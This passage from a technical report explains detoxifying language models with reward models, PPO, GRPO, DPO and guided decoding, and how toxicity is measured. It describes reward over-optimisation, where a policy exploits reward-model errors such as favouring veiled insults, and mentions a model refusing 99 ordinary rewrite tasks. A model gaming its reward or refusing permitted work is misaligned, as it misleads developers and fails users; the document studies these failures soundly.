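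One advantage of this approach with an imperfect reward model is that the documents already exist, so training doesn't produce new text that exploits the classifier's mistakes. But even a low error rate would affect many sentences. If sentences average 25 tokens, the data contains about 130 million of them, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% would mark more than a million harmless sentences as bad. Detoxify was trained on the same very large collection of comments as Faal and Schmitt's reward model. None of these studies tested the method with a classifier trained on a few hundred labels.

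### Costs and current use

| Method | Cost of training | Extra cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | none | n − 1 further completions, and n scores |
| PPO | new completions throughout; usually a value network | none |
| GRPO | several new completions per prompt throughout; no value network | none |
| *Quark* | new completions in each cycle; no value network | one special token |
| DPO | one set of ranked pairs, then ordinary training | none |
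| Marking pretraining data | a score for every sentence, and pretraining from scratch | one special token |

In 2026, developers who use open software usually start with GRPO or DPO. The August 2026 overview in Hugging Face's *TRL* names both in its opening description. Among methods that train on fresh completions, it lists GRPO as stable, along with RLOO, a close relative that compares each completion's score with the average score of the others in its group. It marks a version of DPO that keeps collecting new pairs as experimental. Researchers still use PPO, including for detoxification in *Dr. Post-Training*.

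Default settings mostly reflect work on reasoning. One configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* samples 16 completions per prompt, sets β to 0.001, and scores the completions on accuracy and format. Another sets β to zero. In the flatmate example, the ideal policy with a β of 0.001 would almost always produce the remark about the nurse.

For a small project, best-of-n or rejection is a sensible first use of a new reward model, because it takes no further training and a developer can switch it off at once. It also produces a ranked set of completions for people to inspect. If the highest-scoring ones are evasive or odd, the reward model needs more labels before anyone uses it to change weights. If they look good, they can supply the pairs for DPO, or the developer can use GRPO, which is worth the extra compute when the policy has to keep learning from its current outputs.

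## How far toxicity falls and how it is measured

Training against a reward model can cut a small language model's toxicity scores by more than 90%. But automatic classifiers assign these scores, and people often disagree with them about a detoxified model's text. The largest reductions also relied on scorers built from very large datasets.

### The standard test

Most detoxification studies use the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The model writes 25 completions of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain the two usual summary figures in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one completion that scores above 0.5.

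The two figures can change by quite different amounts. Suppose the highest scores for two prompts are 0.9 and 0.3. The expected maximum is 0.6 and the probability of toxicity is 50%. If training lowers the 0.9 to 0.45, the expected maximum falls to 0.375, but the probability falls to zero, even if a reader would find the new completion nearly as nasty.

Both figures describe the worst of several completions, so they depend on how many the model writes. If each completion has a 2% chance of being toxic, the model will write at least one toxic completion 40% of the time when it writes 25, 33% when it writes 20 and 6% when it writes three. Researchers have used all three numbers of completions, and percentages from studies that used different numbers are not comparable.

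The probability of toxicity is also a poor guide to how often a user would see toxic text. If 4% of prompts lead to at least one toxic completion in 20 tries, the share of toxic completions could be anywhere from 0.2%, if every prompt carries the same small risk, to 4%, if a few prompts always produce toxic completions and the rest never do.

The choice of prompts matters even more. In Hugging Face's experiments, an untreated model with 125 million weights had a mean toxicity score of 0.02 on a sample from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 0.16 on toxic Wikipedia comments.

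Welbl and colleagues found that completions cut off after 20 tokens are often too short for anyone to judge, and that the cut can fall in the middle of a word, leaving a fragment such as "ass" that the classifier scores as toxic. Perspective's scores matched human judgments better when the completions were longer.

### Checking for damage

A model can earn a perfect toxicity score by writing nonsense, so researchers also report perplexity. They usually have a second language model read the completions and record the probability it gives each token:

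perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Gibberish has a high perplexity because it is hard to predict. Fluent text has a low perplexity, but so does dull, repetitive text such as "ha ha ha", where the next "ha" is easy to predict.

Diversity scores help separate the two. A common one, dist-2, divides the number of different pairs of adjacent words by the total number of words. "The cat sat the cat sat" has three different pairs in six words, which gives 0.5. Six words without repetition have five different pairs, which gives 0.83.

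Neither check shows whether the model has lost knowledge. Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on only the 22% of web documents that Perspective scored least toxic. Raters found its text about as grammatical and comprehensible as that of a model trained on all the documents. But it predicted ordinary text about as well as a normal model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%.

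The same researchers proved that measuring how well a model predicts existing text can also miss large changes in what the model writes. Suppose a filter discards 99% of a model's texts about football. The probability of any such text falls by a factor of at most 100, which for a text of 100 tokens adds at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 nats, to the average loss per token. The model's loss on football articles hardly changes, even though it has almost stopped writing about football. A detoxification project should therefore check what its model still writes about, as well as these averages.

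### A judge with the same blind spots

Training the language model raises the score that the reward model gives its text. If the same reward model is then used to measure toxicity, a good score shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether the text improved. For example, if the reward model detects open insults but misses veiled ones, a language model that replaces every open insult with a veiled one would have a measured toxicity of zero.

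Some published experiments may have measured toxicity with the same classifier that supplied the reward. Hugging Face used the standard toxicity measure from its own evaluation library, which by default runs the same hate speech classifier that supplied the reward. *Quark* took its rewards from Perspective, which is also the field's usual tool for measuring toxicity.

Faal and Schmitt trained their own reward model and used a separate classifier, Perspective, to measure toxicity. But they trained the reward model on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels, and Jigsaw also built Perspective, so the two classifiers probably share many mistakes. *Text Detoxification* separates them better, with a reward classifier trained on one dataset of toxic sentences and toxicity measured by a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments.

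Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them on benchmarks labelled with Perspective. A model that has the same errors as Perspective does well on such a test because the benchmark's labels contain those errors too.

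A second classifier is a useful cross-check only if it was trained on other people's judgements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three sets of comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it applies a similar standard of toxicity even though its network is different.

### High scores that people reject

Welbl and colleagues ran the best-known comparison with human judgement. They tried three ways of detoxifying their model: filtering its training data, filtering its output, and steering its internal state with a small classifier during generation. All three methods depend on a toxicity classifier, but none trains a policy against a reward.

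Together, the methods cut the probability of toxicity, by the automatic measure, from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on harmless ones. The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 completions from each version of the model. A random sample would have contained hardly any completions with high Perspective scores, so they included many of these and weighted the results to compensate.

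Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic, and on average their judgements roughly matched Perspective's. But after strong detoxification, the raters considered most completions that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The share of these false alarms grew with the strength of the detoxification, and many of them only mentioned an identity such as "gay".

One reason may be that Jigsaw, according to Hartmann and colleagues, adjusted Perspective's scores to fit a test set in which half the texts were toxic. When toxic text is rarer than that, the same score means a lower chance of toxicity, as with a reward model trained on an enriched sample. A score of 0.75 would mean a 43% chance if 20% of a model's completions were toxic, but a 3% chance if 1% were. So even if the classifier stays the same, most of the completions it flags will be false alarms once the model's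 toxic completions become rare enough.

Automatic toxicity scores can guide training only to a limited extent. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering them further would make the text any less toxic to a human reader. It might only stop the model from writing harmless text that the classifier scores as toxic.

The raters also sometimes disagreed with each other, which explains part of the gap between their ratings and Perspective's scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, within the usual range for toxicity.

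### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective after February 2026 and will close the service on 31 December. After that, nobody will be able to score new models on the scale that most published results use.

That scale changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model occasionally, without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared published scores with new ones for the same texts. The score of one prompt with an obscene insult had risen from 0.11 to 0.89. Most changes went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* had stopped counting as toxic and only 232 had started to. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and rescoring changed the order of 37 models on a widely used leaderboard.

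The shift did not affect all detoxification methods equally, so a table that combines scores from different years can rank the methods in the wrong order. The shift probably also helps explain why untreated GPT-2 scores so differently from one paper to the next. On harmless prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured a 48% probability of toxicity in 2020, and Faal and Schmitt later measured 23%. Faal and Schmitt used 20 tries per prompt instead of 25, but that difference alone could not have lowered the figure below 38%.

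Hartmann and colleagues blame researchers as well as the company. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and once the main benchmarks used it, researchers had a reason to use it in every new paper. They kept using it after they knew about its faults. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own and maintain such tools themselves, and that the main obstacle is that academics get little credit for this work.

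The same team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers against these fixed scores but can't use them to score new completions. For that, the team recommends human labels where possible, or an open classifier with its version recorded.

The replacements for Perspective all have drawbacks. Detoxify covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Open models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, so the results depend on who writes it. The review did not test any of these replacements. It also points out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

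A small project can keep its toxicity scale from shifting by saving a copy of its judge and never updating that copy. If the project later trains a better judge, it can rescore the old completions with both.

### Results from training the weights

Faal and Schmitt report the largest reduction from PPO. They tested the smallest GPT-2 on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless prompts, generating 20 completions per prompt.

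| | Toxic prompts, before | Toxic prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Probability of toxicity | 70% | 4% | 23% | 0.5% |

With 2,000 prompts of each kind, chance can't explain falls this large. The best rival method tested, which continued GPT-2's ordinary training on non-toxic text, reached only 45% on toxic prompts and 14% on harmless ones. The perplexity of the trained model's text stayed within 10% of GPT-2's on six of seven groups of Wikipedia prompts and rose by a third on the seventh, about religion.

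The 0.5% is low enough to be somewhat suspicious. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless completions at random, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have an 18% probability of toxicity over 20 tries. The trained model writes almost nothing that Perspective flags, rightly or wrongly, so it has probably learned to avoid some harmless text too. Faal and Schmitt collected no human ratings of the completions.

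The reward model learned to score toxicity from about 1.4 million comments, 144,000 of them toxic, out of a labelled set of 1.8 million. The training set excluded comments that some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. A project with only 500 labels would struggle to do without its disputed comments, which are often the ones that most need a policy decision.

Hugging Face reports smaller reductions in toxicity. Its developers trained three models with PPO, gave each one 400 toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts, and scored the toxicity of the next 30 tokens.

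| Model | Mean before (standard deviation) | Mean after (standard deviation) | Reduction | Standard error of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 0.163 (0.300) | 0.115 (0.251) | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 (0.318) | 0.092 (0.210) | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 (0.303) | 0.151 (0.280) | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The last column follows from the others. For GPT-J, it is

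√(0.303²/400 + 0.280²/400) = 0.021

GPT-J's measured reduction in toxicity is smaller than its standard error. The data are consistent with anything from a rise of about 0.02 to a fall of about 0.06, so they don't show that training changed the model's toxicity. The 2.7-billion-weight model improved by five standard errors, which is convincing, and the smallest model improved by about two and a half.

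This calculation treats the two sets of 400 scores as unrelated. If both versions of GPT-J continued the same comments, comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise. But a fall of 0.019 could be distinguished from chance only if the two sets of scores had a correlation of nearly 0.8, which is unlikely when each score depends on 30 randomly sampled tokens. The developers would have needed about 3,700 prompts to detect a change this small reliably.

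One of the rewriting models in *Text Detoxification* was an open, 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 2,000 human rewrites and then trained it with GRPO, after which the judge accepted 96% of its rewrites as non-toxic. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on all the available rewrites, about five times as many, the judge accepted 86%.

Halving the 2,000 example rewrites made little difference, which is encouraging for anyone who has few of them, although the reward classifier still had a full set of toxicity labels. The model did need some examples. With GRPO alone, it refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test sentences, and the judge accepted only 78% of the results.

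The trained model also scored higher than the human rewrites on a combined measure of toxicity, meaning and fluency, by 69.6 to 65.4. On toxicity, they differed by only three sentences out of 671. The higher score doesn't mean that people would prefer the model's rewrites, because most of the advantage came from an automatic measure of similarity to the original, and the model had been rewarded during training on a very similar measure. People may have to change more of an insult to rewrite it properly, which would lower their similarity score. On sentences from another dataset, the judge accepted only 71% of the model's rewrites.

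Human labels may not be necessary when the model can already recognise abuse. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had chat models check their own sentences for toxicity and rewrite the toxic ones. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer its rewrites to the originals. On 4,000 prompts from *ToxiGen*, toxic replies from Llama 3.1 fell from 39.5% to 20.0%. Training on a published set of human rewrites lowered the rate only to 27.8%. Perspective scored the replies but was not used to make the training pairs, so this test is less circular than most. The worst reply still scored 0.91, compared with 0.97 before training.

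### Training compared with guided decoding

Guided decoding changes the probability of each token while the model writes and leaves its weights alone. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, describe a recent version called LTLA. The exact rule for a model that should write only acceptable text is

new probability of a token ∝ original probability × chance that the finished text will be acceptable

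Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 60% and "such" 40%, and that 95% of texts that continue with "a" would be acceptable, but only 50% of those that continue with "such". Multiplying each word's probability by its acceptable share gives weights of 0.57 and 0.20. Scaled to add up to 1, these become probabilities of 74% for "a" and 26% for "such".

A language model can't calculate the second factor exactly because it would have to consider every possible ending. LTLA estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text for which the sum over endings is easy to compute. The researchers trained this model on 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. They compared LTLA with earlier methods on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

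| Method | Type | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Diversity (dist-2) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | untreated | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 | 25.6 |
| DAPT | more training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 0.84 | 31.2 |
| PPLM | decoding, steered by a small classifier | 0.520 | 51.8% | 0.86 | 32.6 |
| DExperts | decoding, with two extra language models | 0.314 | 12.8% | 0.84 | 32.4 |
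| PPO | trained on a reward | 0.218 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 14.3 |
| *Quark* | trained on a reward | 0.196 | 3.5% | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| DPO | trained on ranked pairs | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 | 21.6 |
| TRACE | decoding, with a plain hidden Markov model | 0.163 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 29.8 |
| LTLA | decoding, with an improved hidden Markov model | 0.152 | 1.5% | 0.85 | 29.8 |

If the table's figures are taken at face value, guided decoding does slightly better than training. DPO reduced toxicity most among the trained models, but its text was the least varied. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect that some methods with unusually low perplexity and low diversity, including DPO, produce only a narrow range of safe phrases.

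But the rows may not be comparable. DAPT and PPLM appear to make GPT-2 more toxic, although both made it less toxic in earlier tests. This is probably because some figures come from older papers, which used a different version of Perspective. If so, the perplexities may also come from different scoring models, and the low values for PPO and *Quark* do not necessarily indicate repetitive text. Given this uncertainty, the differences among the last five rows are too small to trust.

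Rankings also vary between papers. DExperts halves GPT-2's probability of toxicity in this table, but lowered it only from 23% to 22% in Faal and Schmitt's test on harmless prompts.

LTLA's classifier and Perspective would probably both miss a veiled insult made of ordinary words. To keep the calculation simple, the classifier gives each token its own weight, much like a graded word list. The researchers trained it on scores from Perspective, which itself relies heavily on keywords. They also report that LTLA works on texts of 1,000 tokens, reducing the probability of toxicity from 22.6% to 0.6%. However, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, or roughly 100 tokens. Unless the researchers split the texts before scoring them, most of each text was not scored.

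The two approaches differ more clearly in speed and flexibility. A trained model writes at its normal speed. Among guided decoding methods, LTLA takes 14% longer, those with extra language models take two to three times as long, and PPLM takes 40 times as long. But an operator can switch guided decoding off or change its classifier without retraining the language model.

### Adjusting the prompt instead

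*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, a method that adjusts a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It does not edit the model's weights or token probabilities. TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, has the model write a completion for each version, and scores the completions for toxicity. It then shifts the embeddings in the direction that lowered toxicity and repeats the process until a completion scores below 0.5. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

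On the 1,199 hardest prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic completion in three tries 63.9% of the time. TIDE cut this to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 4.1 to 5.5. The best competing method reached 4.6% with a perplexity of 7.2.

TIDE has a large advantage in this test because it uses Perspective's scores while it works and stops as soon as the score is low enough. The effect shows in expected maximum toxicity, which was lower for the rival method (0.13) than for TIDE (0.16), even though the rival went over the 0.5 threshold far more often. Saglam and Kalogerias also checked their results with Detoxify and still found lower toxicity at similar perplexity, though Detoxify shares much of Perspective's background.

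TIDE is slow, taking up to nine seconds, compared with about one second for a method that guides decoding with a reward model. With 16 random changes per step, three steps require about 50 completions for each one the user sees. The comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to sample 50 ordinary completions and keep the one with the lowest score. The researchers sampled at a very low temperature, at which the model chooses its most likely token nearly every time. Ordinary samples would have been almost identical, so a fair test would need a higher temperature.

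TIDE could use any scorer in place of Perspective, including a reward model trained on a small set of labels, but nobody has tested it with a scorer that makes more mistakes. Because TIDE searches for whatever scores well, it could exploit the scorer's mistakes, much as training does.

Not every method that leaves the weights unchanged works. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, mix the output of a small model trained on safe text into that of a larger one. On the same 1,199 prompts, toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 41.6 to 41.1 in one model, 39.2 to 38.6 in a second, 46.18 to 46.17 in a third, and 41.9 to 38.6 in a fourth. They report no standard deviations. If scores varied as much as in Hugging Face's runs, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and only the fourth model's drop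 would be distinguishable from chance.

Their examples also show why low toxicity and normal perplexity are not enough to ensure that the output makes sense. For a prompt about a film star's politics, the detoxified model wrote "up the upcoming re-election." It continued an unrelated prompt ending in "Hey, man" with the same words, which make no sense there.

### Suppressed or removed

A model that has stopped writing abuse may still be able to write it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined a version of GPT-2 that they had trained with DPO to be less toxic. The parts of the network that promote toxic words had barely changed. Training had made small adjustments throughout the model that kept those parts from becoming active. The researchers could make the model toxic again by undoing this effect.

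This is consistent with the KL penalty, under which the ideal policy makes an insult much rarer but never lowers its probability to exactly zero. A model can therefore match that policy without losing the ability to write abuse.

Filtering the training data, by contrast, can make a model worse at predicting toxic text. When Welbl and colleagues trained a model on only the least toxic documents, its loss rose by 34% on toxic text and 7% on the least toxic text. A classifier built on its hidden states also became slightly worse at recognising toxicity, with F1 falling from 0.78 to 0.73. But the model still wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 41% of toxic prompts.

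Whether suppression is enough depends on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send it text, making abusive output very rare may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and suppressed abilities should be easier to bring back than removed ones. The standard test can't distinguish suppression from removal because it only samples from the model as it stands.

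### Testing a model trained on few labels

None of these experiments trained a reward model on a few hundred human toxicity labels and then trained a language model against it. The closest are Peng and colleagues' experiment with a comic strip and about 1,000 other examples, and Mu and colleagues' with 518 labelled replies, but neither isolates the effect of toxicity labels. The reduction in toxicity to expect from a small set of such labels is therefore unknown.

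A project that uses this method will have to measure its own results, and the number of labels needed depends mainly on the prompts. If training halves the rate of toxic completions from 2% to 1%, labellers would have to judge about 2,300 completions each from the original and trained models to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That could be several times the size of the training set. If the prompts are provocative enough that 20% of the original model's completions are toxic, about 200 completions from each model are enough to detect a fall to 10%. The labellers should not know which model wrote which completion.

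To estimate how often the model is toxic in ordinary use, labellers can check a random sample of ordinary completions, because provocative prompts can't show this rate. If they find nothing toxic in 300 completions, the true rate is probably below 1%.

Welbl and colleagues' approach of choosing more of the high-scoring texts can stretch the budget further. Say a model writes 10,000 completions and a classifier flags 200. Labellers judge 150 of the flagged texts and find 60 toxic, or 40%. They also judge 150 of the other 9,800 and find one. The estimated number of toxic completions is

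200 × 60/150 + 9,800 × 1/150 = 80 + 65 = 145

or about 1.5% of the total. Nearly half of that estimate rests on the single toxic text that the classifier missed. Had the labellers happened to find two, the estimate would have been 2.1%, and had they found none, 0.8%. Most of the remaining budget should therefore go on texts that the classifier considers harmless, even though labellers will find almost nothing in them.

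## What happens when training pushes too hard on the reward model

Suppose 70% of a language model's completions are harmless, 20% are openly toxic and 10% are veiled insults made of ordinary words. The reward model scores harmless text 2 and openly toxic text −2. Its labelled training examples included no veiled insults, and it mistakenly scores them 2.2. The table shows the policy with the highest KL-penalised reward at three values of β, calculated as before by multiplying each original probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling.

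| | Original model | β = 1.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 48.6% |
| Openly toxic | 20% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| Veiled insults | 10% | 14.5% | 17.6% | 51.4% |
| *All toxic text* | 30% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 51.4% |
| *Average reward* | 1.22 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Mild optimisation halves the toxicity, and a β of about 1.1 gives the lowest toxicity rate this reward model can achieve. With a β below about 0.18, the policy is more toxic than the original model. The average reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would choose the most toxic of the three policies. The reward model scores a veiled insult only 0.2 points higher than a harmless text, but at β = 0.1 this error multiplies the odds of the insult over the harmless text by e², or about 7.4.

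The reward model correctly judges 90% of the original model's completions, which would look respectable in a test, but less than half of the final policy's. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible outputs. The least acceptable one, which the original model writes only 2% of the time, earns the highest reward, even though rewards and acceptability are positively correlated in the original model's text.

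The policy also doesn't have to move far from the original model to do this damage. To write only one kind of text, it needs a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of that kind of text. That is 2.3 nats for the veiled insults, and 9.2 nats for a kind of text that makes up one completion in 10,000. Training with a perfect reward model could eliminate all the toxic text in this example at only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, and would need 4.6 nats for a prompt that drew toxic completions 99% of the time. Actual training uses KL divergence less efficiently, but Faal and Schmitt's target of 18 nats still left their policy a lot of room to change in ways unrelated to toxicity.

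### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Gao and colleagues apply a standard classification of the law's forms to reward models, and two of those forms matter most here.

The first comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error. The completions with the highest proxy rewards will tend to be both better than average and luckier than average, so part of any gain is luck. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

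expected true gain = proxy gain × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward among the model's completions and N is the variance of the error. With V = 1 and N = 0.5, two thirds of the gain is real, so a proxy gain of 3 means a true gain of 2. If a smaller label set raised N to 3, only a quarter would be real, and the same proxy gain would be worth 0.75.

This kind of noise makes optimisation less useful but never harmful, because the true gain always rises with the proxy gain. So it can't explain why the true reward eventually falls.

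The second form does explain it. As the policy changes, it writes text unlike anything in the reward model's training set, and patterns from that set stop holding. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than is useful. A toxicity reward model could make the same mistake with friendliness. If most of its harmless examples were warm and most of its toxic ones cold, it might score a gushing reply higher than a plain one, which would teach the policy to gush.

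The veiled insults fall between the two forms. The original model already writes them, so training didn't introduce them. But the error affects the same kind of text every time, so it isn't random noise.

### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and falls. They used a gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold reward model. Their experiment provides evidence about trained language models, but not about toxicity or human labels.

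They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores, with a different a and b for each method. The table also includes results derived from each formula using calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True gain at distance d | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
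| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

Roughly, a measures how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the true reward from best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2, or 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 148 samples. At 16 nats, the output would be no better than the original model's.

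The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. More training data also reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Policy size had surprisingly little effect. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

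Reinforcement learning with PPO moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Best-of-n picks from texts the original model writes, whereas each PPO update builds on the last and can change the policy in ways that affect neither reward. A developer who finds that quality peaks at 4 nats with best-of-n therefore can't use 4 nats as the limit for PPO.

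One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a small reward model with 12 million weights. Its highest-scoring answer out of 10 samples was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". So the gold reward model makes mistakes too, and the curves don't show any harm that comes from errors in the labels. A project with human labellers has the same problem if they don't recognise veiled insults.

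### What the KL penalty does

The KL penalty is meant to protect against over-optimisation by keeping the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy reward at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

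If the result holds generally, choosing β amounts to choosing where training ends, but the penalty doesn't show where the peak is. Both Hugging Face and Faal and Schmitt set their KL targets or penalties without repeated human checks that could have located the peak.

Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods that learn directly from comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the original. With loose KL limits, the best results came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined less, and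 hardly at all with one of the methods.

### How much optimisation a label set can support

The peak must depend on the number of labels, but Gao and colleagues didn't find a formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. For a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, their upper bound is

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

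Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a new prompt. The gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller.

The proof treats the language model as choosing from a long list of responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. The two limits have separate explanations.

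The KL limit applies no matter how good the data are. The original model's choices don't depend on the rewards, so on average it gets an average reward. By a standard inequality, a policy K nats away from the original model can raise this average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

The data limit applies however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of the labelled responses are relevant, the policy can at best find the highest-quality response among roughly 2pM. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so finding better responses takes exponentially more labels.

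Aouad and colleagues also show that, with plenty of data and a large KL budget, a policy can achieve at least about 71% of the upper bound. To build it, they take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy.

If the number of labels is the limiting factor, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the bound by the square root of ln(300,000)/ln(600), which is 1.40. Five hundred times as many labels therefore give about 40% more improvement, or 37% with the exact term and p = 1, so a small set can provide much of the benefit of a huge one.

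To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard. For each of 1,000 prompts, it compared 300 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. A language model then wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy.

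For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M only for the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels. The slow growth is well established, but its exact shape is less certain because each fit used only ten reward models. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the measured gains need not have risen by exactly 40%.

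The curves continued smoothly down to 600 comparisons, without the threshold that Gao and colleagues found at about 2,000. This may be because the pretrained models were better.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the budget by at most 0.69 nats, and multiplying it by ten justifies at most 2.3. With 500 comparisons, the limit is 6.9 nats if all the labelled responses are relevant to a given prompt (p = 1), but 2.4 if only 1% are. Nobody knows the right p for a real project, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked than for setting the first one.

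The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy. They did not test human labels or train a policy. PPO uses KL divergence very differently from these methods, so the KL limit for actual training may be quite different.

Toxicity also fits the theory poorly. Under a normal distribution, there is always a better response to find, at an ever higher KL divergence. But once a text is harmless, it can't become more harmless, and the earlier calculation showed that removing all the toxic text usually takes less than a nat. For detoxification, extra labels are probably more useful for correcting specific mistakes, such as the score of 2.2 for veiled insults, than for justifying a higher KL limit.

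### What over-optimised text looks like

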